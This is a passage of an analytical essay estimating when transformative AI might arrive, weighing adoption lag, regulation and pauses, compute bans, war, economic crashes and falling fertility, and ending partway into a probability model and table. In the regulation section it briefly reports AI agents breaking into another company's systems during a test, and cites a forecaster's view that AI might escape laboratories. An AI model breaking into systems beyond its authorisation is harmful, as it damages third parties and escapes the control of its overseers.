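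A smaller share of firms than of employees say that they use AI. Figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. If that pace continued, half of firms would use AI in roughly five years if growth followed a straight line, or roughly three if it followed the usual S-shaped curve. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5% to 50% of factory power. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that adoption was concentrated in large firms and in industries such as information technology, and was much lower in construction, wholesale trade and small businesses.

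Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse access to a technology with its diffusion, which also depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but much of that use was for chores such as transcribing notes. Only 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

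The reasoning models also show how quickly such a gap can close. Use of reasoning rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically whether to reason at length, and nobody had to retrain.

Effects on profit have been slower to appear. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure, because competition may force firms to pass the gains to customers as lower prices, and firms often spend on reorganisation before they benefit from it. Even so, a large and rapid rise in productivity would probably have shown up in more firms' accounts.

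Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The bottleneck model predicts roughly this result. If writing code makes up half the cost of a release, AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8, and testing, design and approval go no faster, then with σ = 0.3 releases should rise by about 30%. This match doesn't prove the model right, because the 2.8 multiplier (a 180% increase) is the largest effect the researchers found, and coding's half share is only a guess. Downloads did not increase, so some of the new software may also have been of little value to anyone.

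The evidence so far supports Alexander on how fast people start using AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how long that use takes to change output. Byrnes could fairly reply that programmers still have to review the code, and that a true AGI would do the reviewing, testing and marketing. His argument would look much weaker if AI systems took over whole software projects and releases still rose by only a third.

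### A range for the lag

The time between AGI and growth of 20 to 30% a year could reasonably be 3 to 45 years, with about 15 as a middle figure. The low end is close to Alexander's optimistic quarter, and the high end is close to the historical average and the 40 years electricity took to transform factories. The middle figure is longer than Alexander's ten years because TAI requires more than half of knowledge work, and shorter than the personal computer's 20 years because AGI could do much of its own installation. No past technology could do that, so the middle figure is a judgement.

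A lag of three to five years would require several conditions to hold at once. Firms would have to reorganise around weaker systems before AGI arrived, so that they could hand over whole jobs immediately. Capable robots would have to exist already or be quick to build, and the law would have to let machines do the work. AGI would have to be reliable enough that buyers trusted it after only months of testing.

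A lag of 40 years or more is likely only if AGI falls short of what Byrnes describes. It might do most tasks in every job but leave a few for people, so that each firm has to redesign its work around those tasks. Robots might remain expensive, and owners might replace buildings and machines only as they wore out. If 5% of the remaining old stock were replaced each year, replacing 90% of it would take 45 years.

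TAI would miss this century if AGI arrived after 2085 and the lag was 15 years, or if AGI arrived after 2055 and the lag was 45 years. If people permanently kept some essential tasks for themselves, by law or by preference, the lag might never end. Jones and Tonetti simulate that case, assuming that people get better at the remaining tasks by half a percent a year. In their simulations, growth speeds up for a while and then falls to that rate.

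## Regulation and deliberate restraint

Laws cause some of the adoption lag, and governments can also intervene earlier, while researchers are still developing a system. One of Cotra's readers asked her how regulation would affect her predicted dates. To transform the economy, AI would probably have to take over much of management and make many decisions without a person's approval. The reader doubted that voters, politicians and ethics committees would allow that. Cars, electricity and computers faced few regulations when they were new, but nuclear power, human cloning and human genetic engineering faced many.

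How much a government delays TAI depends on whether it regulates the use of AI or its development. Rules on use limit what firms may do with a finished system, so they lengthen only the adoption lag. Rules on development, such as compulsory tests before each large training run, slow research and so delay AGI as well. A ban or pause stops the research it covers while it is in force.

### Nuclear power

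Barnett's main example in 2021 was nuclear power. Its share of the world's electricity rose to about 17% in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. The technology worked, but new plants became very expensive. In the chart Barnett relied on, the cost of a new reactor reached a low of about $1 per watt of capacity around the 1970s and then rose many times over. He blamed burdensome regulation for most of today's cost and thought fairly safe reactors could be built for a fraction of it.

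Regulation can raise construction costs directly by requiring more equipment, inspections and paperwork. Rules can also change while a power plant is under construction, so builders have to redo finished work and owners pay interest for longer before they sell any electricity.

A reader of the essay objected that nuclear power is expensive mainly because reactors are complicated. They need large crews and parts made in tiny quantities, and radiation makes repairs difficult. Reactors with construction already paid off still produced electricity at $29 per megawatt-hour, compared with $28 for paid-off gas plants and as little as $31 for solar power. On these figures, nuclear power would have little or no price advantage even if reactors cost nothing to build. The reader also asked why no other country had written better rules and built cheap reactors. China badly needed a substitute for coal,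 yet it had reportedly started no new nuclear plant since late 2016.

Another participant replied that public fear can distort policy in China too, where a 2017 survey found that only 40% of people supported nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. But China had resumed building reactors by 2019.

Neither side said how much of the rise in cost came from regulation, but a rough calculation shows how large its effect could be. Suppose a reactor costs $1 per watt to build, runs 90% of the time for 40 years, and its owner pays 8% interest. Construction then adds about $11 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, and running the plant adds $29, for a total of about $40. If construction costs ten times as much, it adds $106, and the total is $135. So even if regulation caused all of a tenfold rise in construction costs, it made the electricity a little over three times as expensive. The true effect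 could be somewhat larger, because the running cost includes staff and security that regulators require.

A threefold difference in price was still enough to stop most construction of nuclear plants, since customers could buy the same electricity from a gas plant. Countries that turned away from nuclear power therefore gave up little. The reader expected countries to give up far more if they refused AI that did people's work at a tenth of the cost, and concluded that competition would force regulators to allow it. Another participant answered that if competition had this effect, no industry would be overregulated, and that the cost of a bad rule falls on firms rather than on the regulator.

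The reader then imagined that China banned capable AI and Australia allowed it. With machines mining ore and building factories, Australia might produce more than China within five to ten years. China's economy was about 11 times the size of Australia's, so even if China's economy did not grow, Australia's would have to grow by at least 27% a year to overtake it in ten years, or 62% a year to do so in five. Growth that fast would mean TAI had already arrived in Australia.

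Rapid growth in one country would take longer to show up in gross world product. If a country with 1% of world output grew by 30% a year and all the others grew by 3%, world growth would reach 20% after about 22 years. Strict rules everywhere except in one small country could therefore delay transformative AI, as measured by world growth, by about two decades, or less if other countries relaxed their rules in response.

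Rules on use have been much milder than this for self-driving cars, the closest AI example. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that regulation delayed Waymo by only about five years. Some jobs need no government approval at all, and he expects AI's success in those to win over regulators elsewhere. A delay of 5 to 15 years from rules on use seems a reasonable estimate, but much of it would overlap with the time firms need to reorganise.

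### Human cloning and other cases

Human cloning is a clearer case of lasting restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and nobody has credibly reported cloning a person in the 30 years since. Many countries forbid it, but these laws are easy to keep because most cloned animal embryos die, most people find the idea of cloning a person repellent, and a country that did it would gain almost no advantage over its rivals.

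A small team can break the rules when a forbidden technique becomes cheap, as happened with gene editing. The CRISPR method made editing much easier from 2012, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. His team used ordinary laboratory equipment. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice hasn't spread.

Biologists have also restrained their own research. In 1974 they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with doing much to keep research from getting ahead of safety. But the pause lasted less than a year, and by 1982 companies were selling insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. The article adds that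 competing companies rarely hold back, though competing scientists sometimes do. Boeing, for example, hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for restraint among rivals who have a strong reason to compete. Bertrand Russell said that only a world government could keep nations from developing and using them. A reader of Cotra considers that prediction wrong. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But the leading powers still built thousands of warheads. This restraint also depends on the difficulty of making the material for a bomb, which still takes a large plant that inspectors and spies can look for.

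### Whether governments could stop AI research

AI research also depends on advanced chips, which are hard to make. Frontier models need large numbers of them, and they come from a few very expensive factories. Cotra's reader argued that national governments could easily control these factories, and that an international task force could hardly overlook one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable ones will probably come from a few developers, whom governments can regulate through the computing power they use.

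Governments can also act quickly when they are frightened. In 2020 they told over half the world's population to stay at home, and Cotra's reader thought a global limit on manufacturing one technology had more precedent than that. Another reader replied that the Covid response soon weakened and that politics would now make any such measure partisan. Cotra's reader answered that the response had weakened in nearly every country, whatever its politics, and that past limits on manufacturing had probably lasted longer.

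The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a possible cause of human extinction, has drafted an agreement for governments to delay its creation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The institute believes the agreement would be enough if governments adopted it today, but concedes that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

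Alexander is fairly hopeful about the politics. He gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if the United States wanted one now and approached China. He gives a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to one before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop. China is behind in the race, so almost any delay helps it, and Chinese leaders have said they worry about AI's risks. An AI disaster or a new American administration could change the US position.

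Byrnes, in his reply to Barnett's essay, was much more doubtful. He pictured the development of AGI as mostly writing and testing code inside research departments. Politicians get angry about the algorithms Facebook uses on the public, but they are much harder to interest in what its engineers are trying out in an office. Progress also comes from open-source software and academic papers, and Byrnes saw no precedent for regulating those and no practical way to do it. He expected the political will to appear only after AI systems had escaped from laboratories, when it might be too late.

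An accident of roughly this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. It increased support for restraint, and it happened before anyone had built the out-of-control AGI that Byrnes had in mind. His other point, that research is hard to observe, still holds.

Limits on chips would only partly solve that problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how many past algorithmic innovations researchers could have developed under various caps on computing power. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Export controls probably wouldn't slow it much in rival states either, because those states already have enough hardware for the experiments. If Barnett is right that software progress depends heavily on hardware, a strict enough cap would do more, but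 it would also affect many more people.

### Why a ban gets harder to keep

An agreement that forbids training runs above a certain number of operations would have to keep lowering that limit to block models of the same ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, the limit would have to fall 59,000-fold in a decade. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres, and control through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

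Computing power itself also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these trends divide the cost of training a given model by 3.9 every year. After n years, a model that costs $1 billion in 2026 will cost

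$1 billion ÷ (h × a)^n,

where h is the yearly improvement in hardware and a is the yearly improvement in algorithms. The table shows when the cost would reach $1 million, which thousands of companies and universities could afford, and $1,000, which many private individuals could.

| Progress that continues during the ban | Cost reaches $1 million | Cost reaches $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms at present rates | 2031 | 2036 |
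| Hardware at its present rate, algorithms at a tenth of theirs | 2045 | 2063 |
| Hardware only | 2052 | 2079 |
| Hardware only, with prices halving every 3.5 years | 2061 | 2096 |
| Neither | never | never |

A ban on large training runs that left other research alone would thus become very hard to enforce within about five to ten years. If governments also stopped research on better algorithms, the ban could last for several decades. To make it last until 2100, they would probably have to stop chips from improving too, or keep track of nearly every powerful chip in the world. Either measure would affect the makers and users of phones, cars and games, who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The calculation is for a forbidden model that costs $1 billion to train now. At present rates, a model that cost 1,000 times as much would take only about five years longer to become affordable.

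A pause can also make cheating easier while everyone is still obeying it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

During the pause, the two countries' computing power keeps growing while the best permitted model stays the same. A country six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, could then secretly catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring this takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Under the paper's assumptions, both countries gain from the agreement because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development, but each would still gain from advancing in secret.

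Alexander prefers an agreed slow rate of progress to a halt, because he expects that small groups outside American and Chinese control will eventually find it too easy to race ahead. He thinks a good agreement could gain 20 to 50 years, though the two countries might not need all of that time. An agreement that began in 2035 would end between 2055 and 2085. It could delay TAI past 2100 only if it lasted close to the maximum or other delays followed.

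A ban from 2035 to 2100 would have to survive 65 years of elections, changes of leadership and crises. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 52% chance of lasting that long. At 2% a year the chance falls to 27%, and at 5% to under 4%. These figures assume the risk stays constant, but it would more likely rise, since the cost of breaking the ban would probably keep falling.

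Multiplying Alexander's 40% chance of an agreement by a 4 to 27% chance that it survives gives roughly a 1 to 11% chance of a pause that lasts until 2100. The lower half of that range seems more plausible, because Alexander expects a good pause to last no more than 50 years and the current US government opposes one.

### What companies and governments have done so far

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of American AI companies signed a joint statement about the pace of development. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), a Greek report, they asked the American government to support international means of slowing the development of the most advanced automated systems. They did not ask for an immediate pause, but wanted many countries and laboratories to be able to slow down together if necessary, since one that slowed down alone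 might lose its lead.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei asked for an extra year or two, far less than the 48 years needed to move the Bio Anchors median past 2100.

The pauses companies have announced are even shorter. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian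 states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving researchers from improving its models to making them safe. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have already moved and over 100 more employees are following. But smaller research projects continue during the delay and will recover some of the lost time.

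WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, it makes a year's worth of its earlier progress in about 26 weeks, so a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the time saved.

Rules that apply to every new model could have a larger effect because the delays repeat. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. UA.News reports that it would be about 60 to 90 days at first and that a regulator could extend it.

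If a company now needs six months to produce each new generation, and all work on the next one stops during the wait, then a 14-day wait would multiply the time to TAI by about 1.08 and a 90-day wait by about 1.5. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. To move a median of 2052 past 2100, governments would have to multiply the remaining time by more than 2.8. Amodei also wants them to block models above certain capability thresholds until safety improves. The length of such a block would depend on how hard the safety problems are, so it could delay TAI much longer than a fixed wait.

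OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people and raising the limits as safety methods improve. They have not explained what the government should do or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raises a similar doubt about Anthropic, which is still racing to build superintelligence and so encourages other companies to race.

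None of these proposals has yet become binding American law. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, they promised internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments, and a board committee to receive the reports. These commitments are voluntary and go little further than the leading companies' earlier promises.

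Their agreement to meet regularly about safety standards may matter more. Amodei had warned that companies could break competition law by slowing down together, and four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly doing so. If the accord protects such meetings, companies could coordinate more easily, but they could also use the meetings to protect their own position. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute whose model is about six months behind the leaders, fears that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market.

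The European Union, by contrast, has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These rules mostly govern use, so even when they apply they will affect adoption more than research.

A long pause would need both the United States and China, which agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on what the American government calls superintelligence (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to warn each other directly about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

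After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this limits how fast either country develops AI.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the United States and China still disagree about chips and export controls, which any verified pause would have to settle. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle AI, and would not allow it. By contrast, Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President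 Obama, has proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both countries can ensure that people stay in control.

The measures of 2026 therefore give little direct support for a date after 2100. They are better evidence that restraint is politically possible, since fiercely competing companies endorsed a slowdown within months of a serious incident. A much worse incident could produce a much stronger response, but governments would have to maintain it for decades after the alarm had faded.

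### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many forecasters have not accounted for deliberate restraint in their timelines. Cotra wrote in her report that she did not try to model outside events that might halt the normal progress of AI research. The AI Impacts surveys exclude major disruptions to science. Alexander's timeline, which gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, assumes no international pause.

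These dates are therefore not evidence that the forecasters considered a long pause and found it unlikely. Alexander gives such a pause a 40% chance in the same essay. Cotra's reader pointed out that if regulation delays AI by 20 years, all such forecasts will look poor in hindsight because they omitted one of the most important influences on the date. A forecaster who says clearly that a date assumes no slowdown hasn't misled anyone, but other people can easily omit the assumption when they quote the date.

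Alexander thinks people may still be able to stop AI for ten years or more after AGI exists, so the pause he has in mind could begin after AGI arrives and delay only the economic transformation.

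## War, depression and a shrinking research workforce

Some events could interrupt AI research even if companies and governments don't choose to slow it down. A war could cut off the supply of advanced chips, and a depression could leave few investors willing to pay for them. A falling population would slow research much more gradually, by reducing the number of people who have new ideas.

### War over chip production

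Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a Chinese invasion would shut down most of the world's AI chip production even without a wider war, because other countries would respond with sanctions. They also expect war to become more likely as AGI gets closer. A rival such as Russia might fear that it would lose its export markets and military power if the United States built AGI, and attack before that happened.

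Fighting could destroy chip factories and scatter the engineers who know how to run them. Chips already in data centres would keep working for several years, so research would slow rather than stop. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It had working factories in Taiwan to copy and experienced staff to send. Without those factories and staff, rebuilding might take ten years or more. But ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, is in the Netherlands and would probably survive a war confined to East Asia.

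Economies have recovered quickly from worse destruction. West German industry regained its prewar output by about 1950, five years after defeat, partly because its workers still had their skills. A ten-year interruption would move the Bio Anchors median forecast only from 2052 to 2062. War can also speed up research, as when governments paid for radar, early computers and nuclear reactors in the 1940s.

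The loss would last longer if a war destroyed chipmaking on several continents, killed many of the specialists, or left hostile blocs that refused to trade. International trade did not regain its pre-1914 share of world output until about the 1970s. Chipmakers depend on suppliers in many countries, so a similar break in trade could hold them back for decades. A large nuclear war could do even more damage, and it is the single sudden event that could most clearly delay TAI past 2100.

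### Pandemics, depressions and a collapse in investment

A pandemic kills people but leaves factories and computers intact. During Covid, global life expectancy fell from 72.6 years to 70.9, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, and by 2022 it had recovered in nearly every country. World output passed its 2019 level in 2021. The Black Death killed up to half of Europe's people, and the population took more than a century to recover. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk of natural pandemics to fall as biotechnology improves, but the risk of engineered ones to rise. An engineered pandemic as deadly as the Black Death could kill many of the few thousand people who understand frontier AI or advanced chipmaking.

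In a depression, people keep their skills, but customers buy less and investors lend less. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and returned to its 1929 level in 1936. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include depressions among the events that could prevent transformative AGI by 2043, but a seven-year delay matters much less for a 2100 deadline.

AI investment could also collapse while the rest of the economy stayed healthy. Funding for AI research fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and each time it took roughly a decade to recover. Investors today have far more money at stake, so a crash could be larger. It would still leave data centres and power connections that new owners could buy cheaply, and published research that anyone could use for free.

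Suppose that spending on the largest training run fell by 90% and then grew by only 3% a year. Spending would take 78 years to recover, until after 2100. But if the price of computing kept halving every 3.5 years, the largest affordable run would return to its old size in about ten years. The loss would last much longer if the crash also stopped chipmakers from improving their products, since they need large sales to pay for new factories.

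These cases suggest that most interruptions would delay transformative AI by roughly 5 to 15 years. Moving a median arrival date of 2052 past 2100 would take five delays of ten years each. If such interruptions happened independently, once every 50 years on average, the chance of five or more by 2100 would be about 2%. They aren't fully independent, because a war can cause a depression, but then their delays would overlap.

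### Hanson's deadline for innovation

Robin Hanson thinks a slower process, falling fertility, could stop innovation for centuries. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, an Overcoming Bias post that seems from its arithmetic to date from late 2023, he assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. He expects population to peak in about 30 years and the economy to shrink as population falls. Innovation would then "grind to a halt" until long after fertility recovered.

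Hanson asks how much innovation remains before that pause. In his simplified model, the economy doubles every D years until the peak and then halves every H years forever. A shrinking economy produces only a finite total, even over an infinite time. A growing economy of the same initial size would produce that total in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D) years.

The economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If women had an average of 1.48 children, the population would halve every 60 years. At these rates, the innovation between the peak and the pause would equal what about 43 more years of steady growth would have produced. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73 years, so all the innovation before the pause would equal what steady growth would have produced by 2097. Other fertility rates give totals of about 58 to 92 years.

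Hanson calls it "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by this deadline, which fits his forecast that AI other than brain emulations will take centuries. He may have changed his mind since. In 2026 a reader of Overcoming Bias asked why he no longer seemed to think AGI was decades or centuries away. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied only that he had said nothing about timescales in that post.

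His model can also be used to calculate how late a particular milestone would be. The table uses his growth rate and a 60-year halving time. Its last column moves the peak to 2084, the United Nations' current projection.

| Date if the economy kept growing | Date if population peaks in 2054 | Date if population peaks in 2084 |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 2061 | 2060 |
| 2070 | 2077 | 2070 |
| 2080 | 2105 | 2080 |
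| 2090 | 2168 | 2091 |
| 2100 | not until population recovers | 2107 |

A shrinking economy would do little to change the forecast of anyone who expects TAI by 2060. Even with the early peak, it would delay TAI past 2100 only if TAI would have arrived after about 2078 under steady growth. Cotra's timeline gives about a 30% probability that TAI arrives between 2052 and 2100. If that probability were spread evenly, about 14 percentage points would fall after 2078, and the delay would raise the probability of TAI arriving after 2100 from 20% to about 34%.

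A falling population would also lengthen the delays caused by earlier interruptions. With the 2054 peak, a milestone that steady growth would have delivered in 2070 arrives in 2077. If a war or depression before the peak had set innovation back 15 years, the same milestone would arrive in about 2129, because more of the work would be done while the population was shrinking.

### When knowledge stops growing

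Hanson's argument is a simple version of a standard economic model in which growth comes from new ideas and people are needed to find them. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens in that model when population falls. Knowledge A grows at the rate

(dA/dt) / A = α × N^λ × A^(−β),

where N is the number of people and α is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ is below one if extra people partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues used the same form for AI algorithms, with experimental compute in place of people.

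If N stays constant, knowledge keeps growing without limit, though more and more slowly. If N falls at a constant rate η, knowledge approaches a ceiling:

final knowledge ÷ present knowledge = (1 + βg / (λη))^(1/β),

where g is the present growth rate of knowledge. Jones takes 1% a year for both g and η. With estimates of β and λ from case studies of research, the ceiling is only 60 to 90% above the present level. At 1% a year, steady growth would get there in about 46 to 65 years, so Jones's model leaves slightly more innovation after the peak than Hanson's 43 years.

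In this model, knowledge keeps growing toward the ceiling and gets halfway there in about 49 to 73 years if population falls by 1% a year. Jones reports 85 to 133 years, but his formula gives those figures for a decline of 0.5% a year. If ideas did not get harder to find, the ceiling would be 2.7 times the present level and knowledge would get halfway there in about 97 years.

One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that a lower rate of innovation is still positive, so productivity should keep rising indefinitely. That is right if the population is small but stable, but if it keeps falling, productivity rises by amounts that shrink so fast that they add up to a limited total. Another reader pointed out that the Renaissance followed the Black Death, but granted that the Renaissance was not mainly a technological advance. A third thought that much better institutions could produce more innovation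 than we have today, even with a tenth of the population. Hanson replied that governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation, without much success.

Jones says his results are not a forecast. Groups with high fertility could become a larger share of the population, or medicine could reduce deaths enough to keep the population growing. AI could also help people produce ideas, or produce them itself.

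### How many researchers there could be in 2100

The United Nations projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. On this path, the decline that worries Hanson will have barely begun by then.

Successive United Nations projections have moved towards Hanson's view. In the 2019 projection, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), population was still growing in 2100. The 2022 revision put the peak in 2086, and the 2024 revision put it in 2084. The United Nations now gives an 80% chance of a peak this century, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. It also assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where women have fewer than two children on average, and without that recovery the peak would probably come sooner. The energy consultancy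 Wood Mackenzie thinks population could peak at 8.9 billion by 2053 (*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*, 2026), almost exactly when Hanson expects.

The number of researchers also depends on the share of people who do research. If one person in 1,000 did research in 2024, there were 8.2 million researchers that year. The table shows how many there would be in 2100 if that share stayed the same or doubled.

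| Population path | Population in 2100 | Researchers, same share | Researchers, double the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations projection | 10.2 billion | 10.2 million | 20.4 million |
| Peak of 8.9 billion in 2053, then halving every 60 years | 5.2 billion | 5.2 million | 10.3 million |

Even on the lower path, the world would have more researchers in 2100 than today if the share of people doing research doubled. This could happen without unusual policies, because many talented people still have no chance to do research. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on the researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and women faced barriers to becoming inventors.

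But the share cannot rise forever, and knowledge may grow more slowly than the number of researchers. With β = 3 and λ = 1, one of the pairs of values Jones uses, the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year to keep knowledge growing by 1%. Doubling the number by 2100 would require growth of only 0.9% a year, which would eventually support knowledge growth of about 0.3%. For Our Posterity also highlights an estimate that temporary changes produced 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s.

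These figures are for research as a whole. AI research employs a small fraction of the world's researchers and pays them very well, so it could keep growing for decades by attracting people from other fields. A smaller economy could also limit AI research by leaving less money for chips and experiments.

### AI systems as researchers

Hanson accepts that the economy could keep growing if machines replaced the missing people, but he considers only human-level AI cheap enough to replace them. AI systems could offset a falling population well before they reach that point. If population halves every 60 years, it falls by about 1.2% a year, so tools that made each remaining researcher 1.2% more productive every year would keep the effective workforce constant.

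AI systems already do some of the work that researchers do. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models now complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional a full day. It also notes that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later said they were "rocking the profession". Programming takes up much of an AI researcher's time, but these examples don't show that models can choose which questions are worth studying.

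It is harder to tell whether AI systems have made research progress faster. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which is consistent with AI speeding up research, but Anthropic has also bought far more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity rises by at most about 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gain is too small for progress to speed itself up, but it could be more than enough to offset a shrinking workforce. At 9% a point, models would need to gain only one point every seven years to offset the decline, and at a tenth of that effect, they would need to gain about 1.3 points a year.

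If computing power limits experiments, extra AI researchers will contribute less than these figures suggest, but the loss of human researchers would also matter less. The population argument is strongest if people remain the scarce input and AI systems stop getting better at research before the decline begins, in the 2050s at the earliest. Unless both conditions hold, falling fertility adds little to the chance that TAI arrives after 2100.

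## Combining the reasons in a probability model

Slower hardware, missing abilities, slow adoption, restraint and war could all delay TAI in the same century, and the probability that it arrives after 2100 depends on how these delays combine. Karnofsky noted on Cold Takes that a combined model was missing. The simplest version needs only one equation and a few guesses.

### A model of delay

Let X be the number of years from 2026 to TAI if none of the reasons for delay applied. A slowdown factor s stretches that wait, as slower growth in computing power would. An adoption lag D adds a fixed number of years at the end. TAI then arrives in the year

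2026 + sX + D.

The model treats a long ban as replacing this date rather than pushing it back. Let q be the probability that governments impose a ban and r the probability that a ban, once imposed, lasts past 2100. The model ignores bans that end sooner, so it slightly understates the effect of bans.

Nobody knows X, so the model needs a probability distribution for it. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of X follows a bell curve, is a natural choice because a wait can't be negative but can be very long. Its two parameters are the median wait m and the spread σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. If σ is 0.9, X has about a two-thirds chance of lying between m divided by 2.5 and m multiplied by 2.5. For a baseline median of 2050, m is 24 years and that range runs from 2036 to 2085.

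Without a ban, the probability that TAI arrives after 2100 is

p = Φ( ln( s × m / (74 − D) ) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and 74 is the number of years from 2026 to 2100. With the ban, it becomes

p + q × r × (1 − p).

Suppose that s is 1.5, D is 10 years, q is 10% and r is 70%. With a baseline median of 2050, the slowdown lengthens the median wait from 24 years to 36. The lag leaves 64 of the 74 years before 2100. The logarithm of 36/64 is −0.575, dividing by 0.9 gives −0.639, and 26% of the bell curve lies below that point. The ban has a 7% chance of lasting past 2100, which raises the probability of arrival after 2100 to 31%.

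| Reasons included | Baseline median 2050 | Baseline median 2034 |
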